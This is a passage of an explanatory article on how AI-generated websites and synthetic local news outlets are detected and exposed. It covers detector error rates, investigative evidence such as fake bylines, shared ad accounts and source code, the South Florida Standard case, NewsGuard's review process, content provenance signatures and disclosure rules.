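Most of this gain came from the first five pages. If the errors had been independent, they should have kept falling towards zero, so some sites seem to have been consistently hard to classify.

Accuracy also depended on which pages were tested. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that Binoculars misclassified many lists of links, privacy notices and short texts. When He and Govindan used 15 English pages per site without filtering out such material, they wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of human-written sites and missed 13.7 per cent of machine-written ones.

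### Errors that repeat across a site

Like comments from one account, articles on one site can share whatever caused a false positive, such as a template, a subject or a writer. One of He and Govindan's false positives was htmlbible.com, which hosts the text of the Bible. That text is so common in language models' training data that they predict it very well. This misleads Binoculars, and testing more of the site's pages wouldn't correct the error.

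A few such sites can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose that one human-written site in every 100 has a template that causes the detector to flag 60 per cent of its articles, and that the detector flags 0.4 per cent of articles on the other human-written sites. Its average false positive rate is still about 1 per cent, but the 25-article rule would now wrongly flag about 0.9 per cent of human-written sites, almost all of them sites with the bad template. Precision would be about 85 per cent if 5 per cent of all sites were synthetic, and about 35 per cent if 0.5 per cent were, which is hardly better than the 83 and 32 per cent for single articles.

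Adding a second detector that works differently may help more than checking another 50 articles. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Open Pangram and Binoculars flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their false positives were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would have reduced the false positive rate to about 0.3 per cent. But an AI-generated page would then go undetected if either detector missed it.

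Detectors can also miss AI text across a whole site. In September 2026 Wix, whose software builds websites with AI, overhauled its product. He and Govindan made 67 sites with the new version, and their method missed all of them, although it had caught nearly all of their earlier Wix sites. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Binoculars gave these pages scores typical of human writing, so a larger sample would have increased confidence in the wrong result.

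With Pangram in place of Binoculars, the method caught all 67 sites. But He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars. An investigator checking 50 suspicious sites can easily afford Pangram, but someone searching the whole web for unknown sites may have to use Binoculars and miss those that use the newest models.

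### Real outlets that use a lot of AI

Even with a perfect detector, a pooled score measures only how much of a site is machine-written. An investigator who happened to draw all 50 articles from the weather section of an Advance newspaper would probably flag the paper. Sampling from every section would prevent that mistake, but it would not help with a small newspaper whose reporters gather the facts and have a chatbot write most of the stories.

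Publication dates can help with outlets that have changed hands. After a company buys a respected publication and fills it with machine-written articles, a random sample may still contain many older articles written by people. A study by He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14 per cent of them, the later pages had clearly more machine-like scores, while shuffling the dates at random produced such a shift on only about 1 per cent. An investigator could look for the same shift at a newspaper after its sale. It wouldn't prove that the new owner was deceiving anybody, since the old staff may have started using AI too.

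He and Govindan classed 20.9 per cent of the sites archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written. Many of these sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, and didn't present themselves as news outlets. For a site that does, a pooled score can help establish whether AI produces a substantial portion of its content, but a person has to look at the site to check whether it meets the rest of NewsGuard's definition of an AI content farm.

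## How investigators expose a synthetic outlet

A detector can show that AI probably wrote a site's articles, but not who owns the site or whether its editor exists. To answer those questions, investigators check staff pages, publication times, source code and registration records, and send many emails.

### Leftovers on the page

In 2023 the easiest evidence to find was a chatbot's error message. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found NewsGuard's first 49 sites by searching for such messages. All 49 sites therefore had one, and the sample can't be used to estimate how common the messages were across synthetic news sites.

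A leftover chatbot error message is very strong evidence that an article was machine-generated and published without review. In April 2023, CelebritiesDeaths.com published an article announcing that President Biden had died, which also contained a chatbot's apology for being unable to complete the request. An editor who had read the article would almost certainly have removed the apology. Investigators still have to read the page, because real journalists quote the same phrases when they write about chatbots.

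The absence of error messages means very little now, since operators have had more than three years to learn about this test.

Some operators also publish unfinished text. The "about" page of HistoryFact.in still had blanks for the founding date and the founder's name, but the page came from a free page generator, so the blanks were a sign of carelessness more than of AI use. Press Gazette found a sentence on North London News that ended with a bracketed note that local sources had highlighted Highgate School's cultural role. The note looks like a placeholder for a citation that nobody added.

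### Reporters without a past

Investigators used to catch many fake reporters with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. Sadeghi and Arvanitis used one to show that "Alex" and "Tom", two writers on HarmonyHustle.com, were not authentic. The method works well on stolen photographs, but a newly generated portrait has no earlier copies. The search therefore finds nothing, as it might for a real reporter who has used a picture only once.

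A fake reporter's work history is harder to fabricate than a photo. According to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026), the South Florida Standard credited its editor, Sofia Delgado, with more than 15 years of covering the region's politics. A real journalist with that record would have published hundreds of articles at other outlets. WLRN reports that the site's staff had almost no history elsewhere, apart from a few social media profiles that dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers.

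A whole staff of supposed veterans with no traceable work history is much stronger evidence of a synthetic outlet than one such reporter, who may simply be new. But an operator can build a history over time, as whoever was behind "Margaux Blanchard" did by collecting bylines at real publications.

The company behind a site may be as hard to trace as its staff. North London News claimed on LinkedIn to have two to ten employees, but no real member was listed as working there. Press Gazette could find no other trace of its stated owner, Times Intelligence Media Group. One of the site's two email addresses didn't work, and nobody answered at the other. Unanswered emails alone don't prove much, because small, overworked newspapers ignore them too.

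### Too many articles, and other people's

Some bylines appear on more articles than one person could write. Jean-Marc Manach saw 500 articles under one name in a day, which would require a reporter to finish one about every three minutes for 24 hours. The South Florida Standard's three stories a day were much less suspicious, since several reporters could have managed that. Investigators also need to check what kind of articles appear under a byline, since a real outlet may publish hundreds of press releases or agency reports under one account.

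Investigators show that a site copies its stories by comparing them with earlier ones from other outlets, as Poynter did with Nota's 11 local sites. Two honest reporters can produce similar stories from the same press release, so the best evidence is a match on something only one outlet had, such as an interview or a mistake. Miami New Times' *Robo-Reporting* describes how the local news site Hoodline published, under the byline of a nonexistent "Ethan Anderson", a recycled version of the newspaper's story about an investigation into a deadly police raid.

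Copying shows that the site did not do the reporting, which may matter more to a reader than whether AI was involved. It doesn't prove that the site used AI, because people plagiarise too.

Invented details about real people are often the easiest to check, because somebody knows the truth. *Inside a Surrey ‘local news’ site run by AI* (Vescera, 2026) reports that Surrey Speak, a site in British Columbia, published false information about a Vancouver politician, William Azaroff, and ran an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim.

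### Finding the owner

All of this evidence can show that an outlet is fake without revealing who runs it. The registration record for the site's web address can name the owner, but many owners keep their names out of it. The record's date can still be useful. If a newspaper claims to have been online since 2008 but its address was registered last month, the claim is doubtful. This check fails when an operator has bought an old address, because the date is from the previous owner's registration.

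Advertising accounts can be more revealing. A site's code or a public file on the site usually contains the account number that an advertising company uses to pay the operator. If two sites have the same number, the money probably goes to the same place. An operator can't invent a number without losing the income. But an agency may use one account for several unrelated clients, and a site without ads has no account to find.

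Shared source code varies a great deal in strength, because thousands of unrelated sites may use the same commercial template. How much a match should change an investigator's mind depends on how rare it is:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the operator is the same ÷ chance if the operators are different)

Suppose the odds that two sites have the same operator are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks at the code, and that two sites with the same operator would always share the feature being compared. If they share a template that one in ten unrelated sites also uses, the odds rise to 1 to 100. If they instead share a private account number that only one in 100,000 unrelated sites would have, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of a single operator.

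Matching code may become weaker evidence as more people have AI assistants build their sites. Two strangers who make similar requests to the same assistant could easily get similar code.

AI companies have records of what users asked their models for, which outside investigators lack. OpenAI, for example, could see the Persian instructions behind the "Ervin Hoskins" articles. Such records are about the most direct evidence of how someone produced a text, but they cover only the company's own models, and outsiders usually can't check them. They also may not identify the user, and they didn't in the Hoskins case.

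### From an odd website to Drew Chapin

According to KCRW's media podcast *Question Everything*, the investigation of the South Florida Standard began when Kate Payne, a reporter at The Florida Trib, came across the site. She had never heard of it or of anyone on its staff, although their biographies described long careers in Florida journalism. The stories seemed normal, but many were plagiarised from other outlets. She could see no political agenda and no way for the site to make money, since it had neither ads nor subscriptions.

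Payne (2026), in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, adds that the podcast's host, Brian Reed, first heard about the site from a friend who is also a reporter. Journalists tend to know who else covers their subject, so an ordinary reader in Hialeah would have had much less reason to wonder about Sofia Delgado.

The Florida Trib and the podcast then asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with two decades of experience in web development, to examine the code. Frechette found that the site came from the same source code as the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California. He was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. WLRN doesn't explain how he got that figure, so it is probably an expert's strong opinion rather than a calculated probability.

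The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, Drew Chapin's reputation firm in Philadelphia. The links were a strong lead, but they didn't show who owned the sites, because a firm can leave its links in a website it built for somebody else.

The reporters' names gave investigators another connection. Across the three sites, at least nine matched the names of people who had been accused of fraud or conspiracy, or convicted. The site's administrators, who would not identify themselves, replied by email that AI had generated all the names at random and that any resemblance was a coincidence. Harrison Dupré reports in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down* that an administrator also dismissed any connection with Chapin.

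Archived copies of the San Francisco Download show that at some points in 2023 every reporter on its homepage shared a name with someone convicted of fraud. One was listed as Drew Chapin, the name of a man who had pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors in his start-up. A few matches would be unsurprising, since a common name will often match somebody with a conviction. But if the page listed six reporters and one random name in five matched a convicted fraudster, which seems a high estimate, all six would match by chance only about once in 15,600 tries.

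Some "reporters" also covered subjects related to the crimes of people who shared their names. One who covered cars had the same name as a person convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist.

Harmless articles under a person's name can push news of a conviction further down the search results, which is probably why the sites ran them. Chapin had recommended this general approach to a support group for people convicted of white-collar crimes, telling them to "displace the old stuff". PetaPixel presents this as the purpose of the sites. WLRN is more cautious, probably rightly, because Chapin would not confirm or deny that any particular person was a client.

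When a reporter questioned him later, Chapin accepted responsibility for the South Florida Standard. He called it a six-month experiment in how search engines rank local sites and why his clients' unwanted results were so persistent. His admission is the best evidence of who ran the site, since he had little to gain by inventing it. His account of the experiment is less reliable, because the archived pages from 2023 show that at least one of the sites was far older than six months.

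Chapin said he had set up 17 sites, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors in total. That is about 200 pages and 2,600 visitors per site, or roughly 13 visitors per page. He wouldn't provide a full list of the sites, so nobody can check the totals, and it is unclear how he counted visitors or over what period. The low numbers are consistent with his view that the sites had largely failed with search engines, and with what Kevin DeLuca, the Yale researcher who tested readers' preferences, told the Trib about the low traffic of pink slime sites in general.

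After the Trib began asking questions, the administrators removed the staff biographies and then took the whole site offline. The Internet Archive, which saves old web pages, had kept copies. Without them, the investigators might have lost much of their evidence by asking for comment, so it is sensible to save a site before contacting its owner. Four months after the story appeared, Payne reported that the South Florida Standard's web address redirected visitors to the Trib's investigation.

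The case makes the method look more reliable than it is, partly because we mostly hear about operators who were found. Chapin's sites linked to his own firm, and one had used his name as a byline. An operator who avoided both mistakes would have been much harder to find.

### Asking the people in the bylines

Many of the names on centraljersey.com's author pages belonged to real journalists. Billy Penn spent months watching this site and three others, the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times and the South Philly Review. Its reporters then questioned the people named in the bylines, which they could not have done with invented journalists.

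Steven Bassin, a former sports reporter, had left almost four years before his name appeared on a story about Lionel Messi in October 2026. Andrew Martins had not written for the company's papers since 2018, but in July his name was on a report about a stock market fall. Ken Downey Jr., who now works for WHYY, the public broadcaster that runs Billy Penn, found an accurate biography of himself beside a photograph of another man in similar glasses. The picture of a fourth journalist, Mark Rosman, showed someone of a very different age.

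Their statements are strong evidence that the bylines were false, but much weaker evidence that AI wrote the articles, since a person could have written them under an old account. A technical error might also have attached new stories to a former employee's page, though that is a less likely explanation for the strangers' photographs.

In Nieman Lab's summary of the investigation, Deck categorized it under "zombie sites". The term fits centraljersey.com, which has been the online home of several local papers, including *The Princeton Packet*, founded in 1786. A site with an old address and real reporters would pass most of the checks that exposed the South Florida Standard. Exposing it takes someone who knows the site's history and notices what has changed. Martins, for instance, noticed that his award-winning articles had disappeared from the site.

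### NewsGuard's two stages

Spending months on four sites is far too slow to list thousands, so NewsGuard divides the work between software and people. Pangram's software scans a site and estimates whether AI produced a substantial portion of its content. If it flags the site, an analyst reviews the result to remove false positives and can check the parts of NewsGuard's definition that a text detector doesn't measure, such as whether the site discloses its use of AI.

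With made-up numbers, suppose that 500 of 10,000 sites are AI content farms. The software flags 475 of them and wrongly flags 95 other sites:

| | AI content farms | Other sites | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 500 | 9,500 | |
| After the software | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| After the analysts | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The analysts have to check only 570 sites instead of 10,000, and they remove most of the errors. But they never see the 25 farms that the software missed, so their list will always be too short, however careful they are. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* notes that NewsGuard itself has said the real number is probably much higher.

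NewsGuard's announcement doesn't define "substantial" or give the share of flagged sites that analysts reject. That share would be especially useful because it would show how often the software is wrong on real sites rather than test collections.

### Fifteen minutes to build, weeks to expose

Chapin built a site in 15 minutes in front of a reporter. Nobody has published how many hours it took to expose him, but the work involved two news organisations and at least five people, including Frechette. If they spent a total of 160 hours, which is only a guess, one person working at Chapin's pace could have built 640 sites in that time.

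That comparison is a little unfair because the investigators exposed a network, not just one site. Chapin's 17 sites would have taken a little over four hours to build at that speed, so the investigation would have taken about 38 times as long as building them. Since fewer than 300 publishers launched most of the sites on Manach's list, tracing each site to the rest of its network is probably the best use of an investigator's time.

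Identifying a site as synthetic is also much quicker than identifying its owner. If an analyst needs half an hour per site, checking the 300 to 500 new sites NewsGuard identifies each month would take 150 to 250 hours, or one to two full-time jobs. That is enough for an advertiser who only wants to avoid such sites, but a reader who wants to know whether a politician is paying for one still needs to find out who is behind it.

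The 15 minutes also don't include getting links from other sites and a decent search ranking, which takes an operator longest. Exposure can destroy much of the value of that work, but it is a far smaller threat to an operation like CopyCop, which has set up hundreds of sites and can replace the ones it loses.

### Signing real articles

Publishers could help readers recognise genuine articles by attaching provenance records rather than looking for fakes. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and people use it mostly for pictures, video and audio.

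The publisher's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the content. Changing a single word produces a different hash. The software then uses a secret key to sign the hash, together with a statement of who made the content and how. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If it is valid, the holder of the secret key signed this content and nobody has altered it since.

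A valid signature doesn't make the content true, and the signer can lie about how it was made. Chapin could have signed every story on the South Florida Standard with the site's own key. The signatures would have been valid, but they would have proved only that the articles came from the South Florida Standard. A signed record helps only if readers also have a trustworthy way to learn who holds the key.

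Provenance records would be most useful against sites that copy the name and design of an existing newspaper, because the copy wouldn't have the newspaper's key. They would help less in a case like centraljersey.com, where whoever controls the outlet may also control its key. A key belonging to Bassin personally would be better, since he could take it with him when he left, but his readers would still have to notice that the Messi story lacked his signature.

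Most readers wouldn't, and for now they would be right not to worry about it. Suppose that 10 per cent of articles are synthetic and that none of those has a provenance record. How suspicious a missing record should be depends on how many genuine articles have one:

| Genuine articles with a record | Chance that an article without one is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
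| 95% | 69% |

A missing provenance record is almost no evidence of fakery until nearly every real outlet signs its work. Records also get lost, because a screenshot doesn't carry the original's signature and many platforms remove attached data from uploaded pictures.

### Making operators disclose

The European Union's AI Act says that anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is reasonable for a newspaper whose editor checks a chatbot's draft, but because of it, a missing label doesn't prove that no AI was involved, even at an outlet that obeys the law.

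A disclosure rule gives a regulator grounds to punish an operator, but somebody has to find the operator first. After a journalist worked out that AI had generated the names of the South Florida Standard's reporters, the outlet's administrators readily confirmed it by email.

Honest outlets also have reason not to disclose their use of AI, since a label can make readers trust an accurate article less. Russell and colleagues found that very few of the flagged newspaper articles they read disclosed any use of AI. If that is typical, investigators can't use a missing label to tell fake outlets from real ones.

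A rule about ownership might be more useful than a rule about AI. South Shore News, which has 350 paying subscribers, uses AI to write stories about government meetings in 19 communities near Boston. Kennedy, in *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying*, calls it "appalling" that people pay for it. But its founder and editor, Justin Evans, uses his own name and is also an elected official in Whitman, one of those towns. A subscriber who knows that can watch for bias in the Whitman stories and complain to Evans about errors. Readers of the South Florida Standard, by contrast, could only have written to Sofia Delgado.
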